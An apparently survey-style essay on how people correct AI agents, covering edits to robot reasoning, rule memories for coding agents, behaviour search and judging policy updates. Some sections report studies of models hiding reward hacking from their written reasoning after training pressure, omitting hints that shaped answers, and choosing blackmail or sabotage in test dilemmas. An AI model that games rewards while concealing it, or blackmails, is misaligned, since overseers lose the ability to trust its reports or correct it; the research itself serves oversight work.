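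*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tests such edits in simulated tasks with DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes its reasoning as plain text. The experimenters first corrupted the instruction by swapping one object's name for another, which made the robot fail more often. They then replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. The success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, even though the instruction was still wrong. The text therefore influenced the movements, at least in tasks where the scene allows several goals and only language determines which one is right. The model had written the replacement text itself, so a person's edit might not work as well.

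The effect of an edit also depends on what it changes. According to *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026), the same robot's movements were sensitive to changes in object names but not to the order of the steps or to spatial words. If this holds for other robots, changing "hammer" to "screwdriver" could repair an action, while changing "left" to "right" might alter only the text. The paper also describes a system that predicts, while a robot is still writing its reasoning, whether that reasoning will be correct, and steers it if necessary. The steering made the reasoning more accurate, but the corrections had no clear link to what the robot did later, even though its actions did respond to its text.

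*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) found that when a model wrote out its reasoning before acting, the reasoning had a strong causal effect on its decisions, but could also make stronger models perform worse. One possible reason is that a written description leaves out details of a changing scene. Making actions depend more heavily on the text gives the user more control, but also increases the effect of any mistakes in the text.

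Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, try to improve the reasoning itself. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to score whether each step fits what the robot can see and follows from the step before, and used its scores as a reward in further training. In a test with rare, artificially generated situations, the resulting policy was 1.6 times as responsive to the unusual circumstances as a leading alternative. The critic scores only the text, so a high score can't prove that the text produced the action, but the improvement in the test was in what the policy did.

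Another difficulty is that language models may undo a user's corrections to their reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted mistakes into the reasoning of 13 models as they solved mathematics problems. Arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50% to 60% but affected larger models much less. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) likewise found that models trained to reason at length mostly withstood changes to their reasoning, although the changes made them less efficient. This robustness is useful when the inserted text is wrong, but a user's correction is also inserted text, and neither study tested whether models that recover well from mistakes are just as good at undoing corrections.

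### When training changes only the words

A person also can't correct a reason the agent leaves out. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examined how often written reasoning omits what influenced an answer. The researchers slipped hints into questions and looked for cases where the model changed its answer to match. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

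Penalising bad reasoning during training may not be a good way to deal with it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case where Google did this by accident. A penalty meant to stop a language model from taking shortcuts, such as satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures.

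| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The problem had grown, but anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty had removed more than half of it. As a rough illustration, suppose the 26% increase in signs means that the model took 26% more shortcuts. For every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

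Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. According to Naru News, OpenAI also found in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning reduced its cheating but didn't end it, while talk of cheating disappeared from the reasoning. Google gives its own result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

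A correction therefore has to change the agent's behaviour, not only its account of that behaviour. Deleting the opponent from the Pong agent's concepts does this, because the opponent's position can affect the agent's choice only through those concepts. Editing a robot's reasoning changes its movement only as far as the movement depends on the edited words. The accidental penalty in Google's training run shows how much a model's behaviour can differ from its stated reasoning. Google could detect the difference only because it had measured the shortcuts in the model's solutions separately from the words in its reasoning.

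## Fixed templates compared with free language

When Arzate Cruz and Igarashi built the Super Mario system in 2021, a fixed sentence template was a practical way to make a player's words usable by a program. Language models can now process almost any sentence, so a player could type "jump when an enemy gets close". Whether that would work better depends on how much the template can express and how the system handles words that fit none of the template's slots.

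The bot's variable table gives a rough idea of how much the template can express, though this calculation is not in the paper. The table has nine terrain squares with three values each, six yes/no variables, and two enemy distances with seven values each, which makes 53 values. These form 53 × 52 / 2 = 1,378 pairs. Removing the 75 that combine two values of the same variable, which can't both be true, leaves 1,303 possible two-feature conditions. With ten actions to choose from, a player can make 13,030 different corrections for each goal. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so one such correction carries at most log₂ 13,030, or about 13.7 bits, compared with at most one bit for a "good" or "bad".

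A correction carries 13.7 bits only if all 13,030 possible corrections are equally likely, so the real figure is lower. Someone who has just watched Mario hit an enemy might seriously consider only three conditions and two actions. That makes six possible corrections, or 2.6 bits if they are equally likely. Many of the 1,303 conditions may also never occur in a level.

Still, each of the 13,030 sentences has a defined effect, because each slot has a fixed use. The program could calculate a sentence's scope from its wording. A condition on two yes/no variables covers a quarter of the nominal states, one on two terrain squares covers a ninth, and one on both enemy distances covers 1 in 49. The wording therefore determines where the patch applies, though the player may have meant something else and practice may not produce a good jump.

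A template also shows users what they can't request. For example, a player who wants Mario to jump only at approaching enemies may see that the menu has no option for direction. If the player typed the request instead, a language model might match it to the most similar available variable, the enemy's distance. The player would notice the mistake only when Mario jumped at an enemy that was walking away.

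### What richer feedback is worth

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much easier learning becomes when feedback contains more than a score. In one example, an agent has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step. Their measure of difficulty is roughly the largest number of attempts that could each still give the agent new information about the reward. The last column of the table applies their results to an invented case with five steps and ten options per step, ignoring constant factors.

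| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Five steps, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether every step was right | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step was the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| What the first wrong step should have been | L | 5 |
| The whole correct sequence | Neither | 1 |

These gains come from the content of the feedback, which does not require free language. A form with two blanks, "step __ should have been __", could express everything in the third row. Free language is more useful when nobody could have known in advance which blanks the form would need.

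The results also assume that the agent can tell which theories about the task each piece of feedback rules out. This is easy with a menu choice, but an agent could misread a remark such as "too risky" and rule out the correct theory. In Xu and colleagues' practical method, HELiX, a language model proposes several theories that fit the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it tries the action that scores highest under any of them. In Battleship and Minesweeper, this earned more reward than settling on a single theory each time.

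*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared written criticism with scores. The researchers trained a small language model to imitate people in ten kinds of task, such as haggling over a price. After each attempt, a judge model wrote a critique, and the small model tried again with access to the critique. Training used both attempts, so the model did not need critiques afterwards. It scored 0.726 on average, compared with 0.678 when trained on scores alone. The gain was large when the model had to recognise a particular person's writing style (0.61 against 0.47), but the model did slightly worse on two of the ten tasks.

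In the haggling task, the judge assessed several aspects of each conversation, and training on scores reduced them to one number. The model trained on scores became worse at keeping secrets, while training on critiques largely prevented this. A template with a separate field for each aspect might have prevented it too, but Sun and colleagues compared their method only with training on a single score and with other ways of using critiques.

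### From a remark to a rule

People seldom specify where a remark applies or for how long. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out that the same feedback can affect a single attempt or all of an agent's later behaviour, depending on when the agent uses it. They also warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong, that stored lessons can carry a mistake into later tasks, and that attackers can plant false feedback in text the agent reads. A menu is safer against such attacks because it accepts only the listed corrections.

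In an example from *RLVF* (2024), a user tells a language model not to use emojis in emails to their boss. Models given such feedback in their instructions also applied it where it wasn't relevant. The paper's method trained the model on examples where the feedback applied while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. This reduced the problem by 30%.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, deal with scope more explicitly. Their system works with coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run programs. It leaves the model itself unchanged and builds a library of rules from the user's remarks:

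1. A language model checks whether a message may contain a lasting correction. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, but the same request for the whole project is lasting.
2. If there may be one, the model reads the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what is still acceptable. It has to support its interpretation with the user's exact words.
3. It compares the correction with the existing rules and revises, replaces or adds a rule. Each rule records a behaviour, a scope, conditions and exceptions. If the scope is unclear, the system doesn't create a rule.
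4. The system writes a check for the rule, with three to nine test cases. A separate model call labels the cases without seeing the expected answers, and the system uses the check only if the labels agree and the check itself gives the right answer in every case. A clear rule without a reliable check still serves as guidance.
5. In later tasks, the system shows the agent the rules that apply. It can run checks before an action, after the agent produces a file, and before the agent delivers its answer. A failed check can block an action or send work back for revision.

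A menu of variables and values can't express a rule that depends on what a comment means. For example, a user asks the agent to preserve comments that explain why a workaround is needed. The agent later edits a file in which a comment explains that the program retries once because an old proxy server closes idle connections. The agent can reword this explanation and still follow the rule, but it breaks the rule if it keeps the retry and deletes the explanation.

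The stored rule is also a kind of template, but a language model fills in the slots. In a test on 192 instructions, the model's storage decision, scope and triggering condition were all correct in 175 cases. It rejected all 48 temporary instructions. It turned 105 of the 120 lasting ones into rules that kept the intended meaning, and lost or distorted the other 15. A Mario player, by contrast, fills in the slots directly and can see any mistake. A coding agent could offer similar protection by showing the user each new rule for approval.

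### How often the agents followed the rules

An agent can store a correction and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues built 19 tasks, with 29 preferences to check, from real corrections in about two months of one user's coding sessions. Without any reminder, six models satisfied 31.6% of the preferences on average. With Mem0, a general memory system that retrieves relevant past corrections, they satisfied 42.5%. Putting all the rules in the agent's instructions raised the figure to 55.0%, and giving the relevant rules explicit criteria and checking them raised it to 70.1%.

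In the main experiment, simulated users, each with a written list of preferences, corrected the agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and tested it on new tasks without further corrections. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the agent violated at least one preference. PGMem was the best of the rival memory systems. "Rules as text" means the agent received TellOnce's whole library without selection or checks.

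| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | Rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 73.6 | 54.6 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 68.8 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 36.5 | 16.8 | 13.6 |
| Travel planning, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 15.6 | 16.9 | 12.6 |
| Travel planning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 32.7 | 18.2 | 14.5 |

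In travel planning, most of the improvement came from writing the corrections down as rules, and selecting and checking the rules added only three or four points. In ClawArena, where files and information change during the task, selecting and checking them added 17 to 20 points. Even so, the full system violated a preference on more than a third of ClawArena questions. The agents' task performance hardly changed.

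The simulated users make these results less certain. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulator with five real researchers at 790 points in recorded conversations. It was good at recognising when a researcher would object, but its correction expressed the researcher's preference only 67% of the time. The same model, GPT-6 Luna, also simulated the users, learned the rules, ran the model-based checks and scored the results. It may interpret its own phrasing more easily than a person's, and it may give higher scores to answers that were revised to pass its own checks. PGMem would also benefit from the first effect, because GPT-6 Luna managed its memory, but not from the second.

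Selecting rules also became less reliable as the library grew. With 47 rules, the system found 93% of those that applied to a task, but with 497 it found only 80%. The Mario program checks whether a patch applies by comparing variables, so it can't miss a matching patch, however many there are.

### Talking to a robot while it works

TellOnce learns from remarks about an agent's work. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *WCM*, also let a person question and redirect a robot in the middle of a task. Their World-Cognition Model has four layers:

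- **Sensing** turns images, depth measurements and other signals into a description of the objects nearby, including which parts the robot can grasp or open.
- **Logic** combines this description with the user's current instruction and relevant memories. It produces a reason, the next action and the outcome it expects.
- **Action** carries out the step using existing skills such as reaching and grasping.
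- **Knowledge** stores the goal, recent actions and their outcomes, the user's feedback, and experience from earlier tasks.

After each step, the program compares the actual outcome o with the expected outcome ô. If the mismatch Δ(o, ô) is no greater than a threshold ε, the robot continues. Otherwise, Logic reasons again or asks the user for clarification. Reasoning, conversation and movement run at the same time, so a user can speak while the arm is moving, and the program drops any planned actions that no longer fit.

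The user can also teach the robot a difficult task by talking it through each step. The robot stores the procedure for similar tasks, and the episode later becomes training data for Logic. The training loss is L_auto + λL_teach, where L_auto covers what the robot did by itself, L_teach covers what people taught it, and λ is at least 1, so taught examples can count for more. Before training, a group of stronger models rewrites the recorded reasoning to remove detours and inconsistencies, which could change what the user meant.

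Chen and Zhou tested the system on nine spoken requests, such as "Hand me the honey", with 9 to 15 attempts at each. Success rates ranged from 64% to 86% and averaged 73.8%. Carrying a screwdriver to a drawer worked less than 20% of the time before teaching and in 9 of 13 attempts (69%) afterwards. Further training on the refined records raised this to 82%, but with so few attempts, that gain amounts to fewer than two successes.

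These figures don't measure what the conversation contributed, because the researchers didn't test a version without dialogue. They did test versions that couldn't reason and move at the same time, which were slower, and versions with simpler sensing, which failed far more often. No other system attempted the nine tasks. The researchers also didn't measure whether the robot's explanations were accurate or how often an interruption led to the right change. Cyberbrain, the company that funded the work, owns the system. The screwdriver result is a promising sign that people can teach a robot in ordinary language, but a menu of steps might have worked equally well.

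### Whether reasons help a correction generalise

In the Mario template, the reason for an action is a condition, such as an enemy at a certain distance, but in free language a person can also give a purpose. For example, a user might tell a coding agent to delete its debug files because a colleague will run everything in that folder. An agent that understood this could infer that a leftover test script should also be deleted, even though the user didn't mention it.

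The evidence that reasons help in this way comes mostly from training by developers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. They tested it on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and measured how often it did so.

| Training examples | Amount, in tokens | Harmful choices |
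|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Right actions in similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, in greater number | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the model in the examples always refused the harmful option, but its responses differed in how fully they worked through the ethical reasons for refusing. In the advice examples, a person faced the dilemma and the model only advised. These examples were much less like the test, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit, which matters because training on cases like the test can lower the test score without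 fixing the wider problem.

The quality of the explanations also mattered. In the final step of preparing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, only slightly lower than with no training. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons, because the instructions that produced more reasoning also included requests for honesty, openness or deference to people, and the rewriting may have improved the advice itself.

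Model spec midtraining, a related method from Anthropic, is based on the idea that examples of good behaviour don't fully determine how a model should generalise. The model therefore trains first on documents that discuss what its guidelines require and why, then on examples of following them.

Kutasov and colleagues used thousands of examples, compared many versions of their data and could discard those that worked badly. A user who corrects one decision gives one sentence and may never see most of the situations it affects. The researchers also took their reasons from general principles in a long document, whereas a user's reason may be personal. FLEX, which uses a language model's common sense to extend corrections, worked poorly for unusual preferences.

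Developers and users also want different amounts of generalisation. A developer who teaches a model not to blackmail anyone wants the lesson to apply everywhere. A user who asks an agent to delete the debug files may be annoyed if it also deletes a test script that a colleague needed.

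## Finding the fault and checking the fix

Whether a person types a correction or picks it from a menu, they have to judge when the agent goes wrong and whether the change made it better. Both were fairly easy in the Mario study, because the level had three known trouble spots and a player could see that a repair had worked when Mario got past one. Faults are harder to find in an agent that drives along an endless motorway, because it may misbehave only once in several minutes, in one lane and beside one kind of traffic.

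### Searching an agent's behaviour

Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) note in *ASQ-IT* that a user of Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's interface might have to scan a long video to find a particular behaviour. In their own system, the user describes a stretch of behaviour and gets back matching clips. They suggest combining the two, so that a user could find a clip with ASQ-IT and then ask the agent about a decision in it.

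ASQ-IT does not need access to the agent's reward or the inner workings of its policy. It runs the agent in advance and records what happens. For each frame, it records which of a set of simple statements are true, such as "the car is in lane 1" or "the car is behind another car". An expert writes a rule that defines when each statement is true, for example the range of positions that counts as lane 1.

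The researchers first let people ask for clips in their own words. In a version for the game Frogger, people made requests such as "The Frog can jump longer", which were too vague to search for. A typed template gave clearer queries, and drop-down menus then removed typing errors. In the final version, the user describes the clip's first and last frames and sets a constraint on what happens between them. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

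Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets out from behind slower traffic.

1. The user sets the start to "lane 1" and "behind", the end to "lane 4", and the constraint to "behind changes".
2. The program translates these choices into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time: (lane-1 ∧ behind) ∧ F ¬behind ∧ F G lane-4. The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The first bracket describes the first frame. In a clip of limited length, F G lane-4 is true if the last frame shows the car in lane 4.
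3. The program turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recording frame by frame and stops when it has just completed a match.
4. A reversed automaton reads backwards from that frame to find where the match begins.
5. The program cuts out the clip and resumes the search at the next frame.

Here is an invented recording of six frames.

| Frame | Lane | Behind a car? |
|---|---|---|
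| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | No |
| 5 | 3 | No |
| 6 | 4 | No |

The forward search stops at frame 6, the first with the car in lane 4. The backward search rejects frames 6, 5 and 4 as starting points because the car isn't in lane 1, and accepts frame 3. The clip therefore runs from frame 3 to frame 6. For ten test queries, translation took 1.2 seconds on average, the search 0.2 seconds and making the video 0.4 seconds.

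The user sees only things the agent did. One participant asked for a difficult lane change to see whether the agent would fail, and the experimenter had to explain that the program returns only clips that satisfy the whole query. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may never behave that way or the situation may not have come up in the recordings.

Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people had about ten minutes of instruction, then answered six multiple-choice questions on matching queries with clips or descriptions. On four of them, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint.

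### Looking for a trigger

Their second study tested whether such queries help people find a fault. The researchers made a faulty driver by joining two policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning had to work out what triggered the change. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used HIGHLIGHTS, an older method that selects clips of moments when, by the agent's estimates, its choice of action matters most.

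Each student watched two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used the assigned system to test them. An exact answer scored 3 points, a partly correct answer 1, and an unrelated answer 0. At the first stage, students could suggest several triggers, and a list that included the right one scored 2.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions | 1.0 | 2.0 |
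| Average score for final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| People whose score rose | 4 | 1 |
| People whose score fell | 0 | 3 |
| People who found the exact trigger | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

These figures favour ASQ-IT but are weak evidence. If the two systems were equally good, a gap as large as four out of eight against one out of five would still occur more than half the time. The changes in score are also hard to compare, because the final answer had to be a single trigger and so could not score 2. Anyone who started with 2 therefore had to go up or down, and this applied to three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users and one of the eight ASQ-IT users.

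The way people worked is more informative. One ASQ-IT user suspected that the trigger was being in lane 2 above another car. The user first asked for clips of that situation and saw the car lose control. The user then searched for clips of being above a car without specifying a lane, and of being in lane 2 whatever the other cars were doing, which ruled out either condition alone as the trigger. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't run such tests because they had no control over which clips came next. One said that even a hundred more clips wouldn't help, "because I need to refute".

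"In lane 2 and above a car" is also the kind of two-feature condition that a Mario player puts into a correction, so ASQ-IT could help a player set a patch's scope as well as find a fault. A query for clips that start with coins above Mario and end in his death might have exposed the trigger for B1, which the bot's own explanation omitted. The player would still need some reason to suspect the coins, and the menus would need an entry for them. In the study, participants could specify the trigger exactly using the menus, and the researchers had told them all what the misbehaviour looked like. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users could start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression, then move on to queries.

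A program can also search for weak decisions by itself. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025), the program enforces a rule while the agent acts and reports a weakness if the agent then earns significantly more reward. This method found weaknesses in every kind of test the paper reports. However, like the automated repairs that judge success by the existing reward, it can't detect errors in that reward.

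Automated diagnosis deals with a different kind of fault, in which the agent picks a sensible action that doesn't have its usual effect. Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define versions of this problem and provide recorded failures from seven environments, but test no method. Their earlier paper, *Diagnosing Non-Intermittent Anomalies in Reinforcement Learning Policy Executions* (2024), compares the states an agent reached with a simulation of normal operation. In its example, a car's left acceleration stops working. The real and simulated positions agree at step 5 and differ at step 7, so the first failure came at step 6 or 7. This method would find nothing wrong with the Mario bot, because running right worked normally and the mistake was choosing to run. With a physical robot, though, such failures would be worth checking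 for first, because correcting the policy won't fix broken hardware.

### Judging whether an update helped

The natural way to test a correction is to replay the scene that prompted it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well this works. They had 280 people correct an agent that moved around a grid collecting coloured balls. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for entering lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these rules and played three practice games.

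In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent on one board and named a better action wherever they disagreed with its choice. The program didn't retrain the agent. It had six policies, each trained beforehand with different preferences about balls and lava, and from those close to the current policy it picked the one that agreed most often with all the participant's corrections so far. What happened next depended on the group:

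- The control group learned that the agent had changed and had to accept the new policy.
- The replay group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- The random group saw both policies on a board chosen at random.
- The high-contrast group saw both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

Everyone outside the control group could keep the new policy or return to the old one. The researchers averaged each policy's scores over 18 boards to decide which was better in general.

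A policy can follow a correction and still be worse overall, as in this invented case.

| | Corrected board | Another board |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | Takes a blue and a red ball in 20 steps: 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 | Takes a blue ball and avoids lava in 30 steps: 4 − 3 = 1 |
| New policy | Takes only the blue ball in 20 steps: 4 − 2 = 2 | Takes a blue ball but crosses two lava tiles in 20 steps: 4 − 6 − 2 = −4 |

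The user objected to the red ball, and the new policy leaves it alone. In a replay, the new policy scores 2 points more on one board but 5 points fewer on the other, so the average over the two boards falls from 0.5 to −1.

In the control group, updates improved performance on the corrected board in 74% of comparisons, but general performance in only 65%. A substantial minority of updates were therefore bad, and the groups that could choose needed to recognise them. The table compares how well the two main groups did this.

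| | Replay | High contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the better policy overall, when the update made the agent worse | 42.0% | 72.7% |
| Chose the better policy for the corrected board, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Average rating for showing how feedback had changed the agent | 5.06 | 4.55 |

People accepted 58% of the harmful updates after a replay and 27% after a high-contrast comparison. If 35 out of 100 updates were harmful, replay users would accept about 20 of them and high-contrast users about 10. Replays were better for judging the corrected board, and people rated them higher for showing the effect of their feedback. That rating was accurate because a replay shows whether the agent followed the correction, though not what else changed.

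Rejecting bad updates led to better agents. The high-contrast group's final agents scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 for the random group and 8.11 for the control group. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play a round that determined their bonus. In the high-contrast group, but not in the other two, participants who let the agent play had significantly better agents than those who played themselves. This suggests that the high-contrast group had a more accurate idea of what their agents could do.

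People can also fail to notice that an improvement carries over to new situations. In *InterPReT* (2026), 34 people taught a driving agent, half of them with a method that also used their driving instructions. Users of that method rated their agents' driving higher than the other group did on the track they had seen, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on unseen tracks. The researchers concluded that users could recognise better driving but not the features that allowed it to generalise.

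### Do people assume that feedback helps?

Solomon and colleagues attribute the replay group's mistakes partly to a tendency to assume that any update is an improvement. They had warned participants before each comparison that an update could make the agent worse, so if this assumption did contribute to the mistakes, the warning wasn't enough to prevent them.

However, the replays themselves may have been misleading. In the control group, 74% of updates improved performance on the corrected board, but only 65% improved general performance. So at least 9 of every 100 updates helped on the corrected board without helping generally, which is at least a quarter of the 35 that brought no general improvement. Someone who accepts such an update after a replay has judged the replay correctly but has seen too little evidence to judge general performance.

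In other experiments, giving feedback made people more critical. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who gave feedback to an image-recognition system thought it less accurate and trusted it less than people who gave none, whether or not its accuracy had changed.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) extended that work with systems whose accuracy stayed at 80%. In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a program had found the faces in photographs. Their estimates of its accuracy fell over three rounds. People who redrew the boxes around faces judged the program's change more negatively than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling people that the program was learning from them made no significant difference.

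The other two experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. People's estimates of its accuracy rose from round to round, although the program never changed. This happened even among people who gave no feedback and didn't expect the program to learn, so belief in the effect of their own feedback can't fully explain the rise. They may have grown used to the program's way of reasoning.

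Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a face is either in the box or not, whereas people can disagree about which words best indicate a topic. Redrawing a box may make an obvious error more memorable, while choosing words may feel more like teaching the program to think as they do. This explanation remains a hypothesis because the experiments also differed in their materials and in the number of items per round. Mario players make both kinds of correction: they correct obvious errors, such as fatal collisions, and style of play, which is a matter of taste. They might misjudge the two kinds of repair in opposite directions.

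### Finding a revealing comparison without the true score

The main limit of Solomon and colleagues' result is that their program found the high-contrast board by using the true scoring rule to calculate both policies' scores on different boards. A system that had this rule could average the scores and reject every harmful update without asking anyone. But people correct agents largely because the system's reward may differ from what they want. If a program used a faulty reward to choose the comparison, it could leave out exactly the behaviour the user would object to.

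Even with the right rule, a single board can mislead. Suppose an update gains 0.5 points on each of 17 boards and loses 5 on the last. It helps by about 0.2 points per board on average, but the high-contrast comparison shows only the loss. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem in the study, since high-contrast users recognised updates that helped overall at least as well as replay users did.

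The 65% success rate is specific to the fixed set of six policies. Each update replaced the agent's whole policy with one trained on different preferences, so large side effects were likely and probably easy to see. Retraining an agent on a few corrections might cause subtler changes, which even a well-chosen comparison could fail to reveal. The participants also judged the agents by a scoring rule they had been given, and people who judge by their own preferences may be less consistent.

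An earlier method, from *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021), finds revealing scenes without the true reward. It lets one agent play and checks what a second agent would do in each state. When the two disagree, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program then rewinds and lets the first continue. The program ranks these disagreements by the difference in value between the states the two agents end up in. A state's value is the sum of the two agents' estimates, each rescaled to between 0 and 1.

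In the first study, 74 people had to identify the better of two Frogger agents. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw disagreements did significantly better than people who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. These agents had all trained on the same reward, which suits the way disagreements are ranked, by adding both agents' values for each outcome and comparing the totals. If both agents consider one outcome good (0.9 and 0.8) and the other bad (0.2 and 0.3), the totals are 1.7 and 0.5, and the disagreement ranks high.

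This ranking could fail when a correction changes the agent's goal. Suppose the old bot values reaching a coin at 0.9 and killing an enemy at 0.2, while the corrected bot values them at 0.2 and 0.9. Each outcome then totals 1.1 across the two bots, so the program would rank the disagreement last, even though it shows exactly what the correction changed. In Amitai and Amir's second study, 45 people compared driving agents with different rewards, and the disagreements helped significantly with only one of the two pairs. The researchers attributed the mixed results to which scenes happened to appear in the clips, so the study neither confirms nor rules out this weakness.

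The Mario program could avoid using values altogether. A patch changes the bot's choices only in states that match the player's condition, so the program can look for side effects there. It could pick a few matching scenes that differ most from the corrected one, such as one with a cliff ahead, and run the old and new bots side by side in each. The player would then judge the results by what they want. These short comparisons would still miss problems later in the level, in places the old bot had rarely reached.
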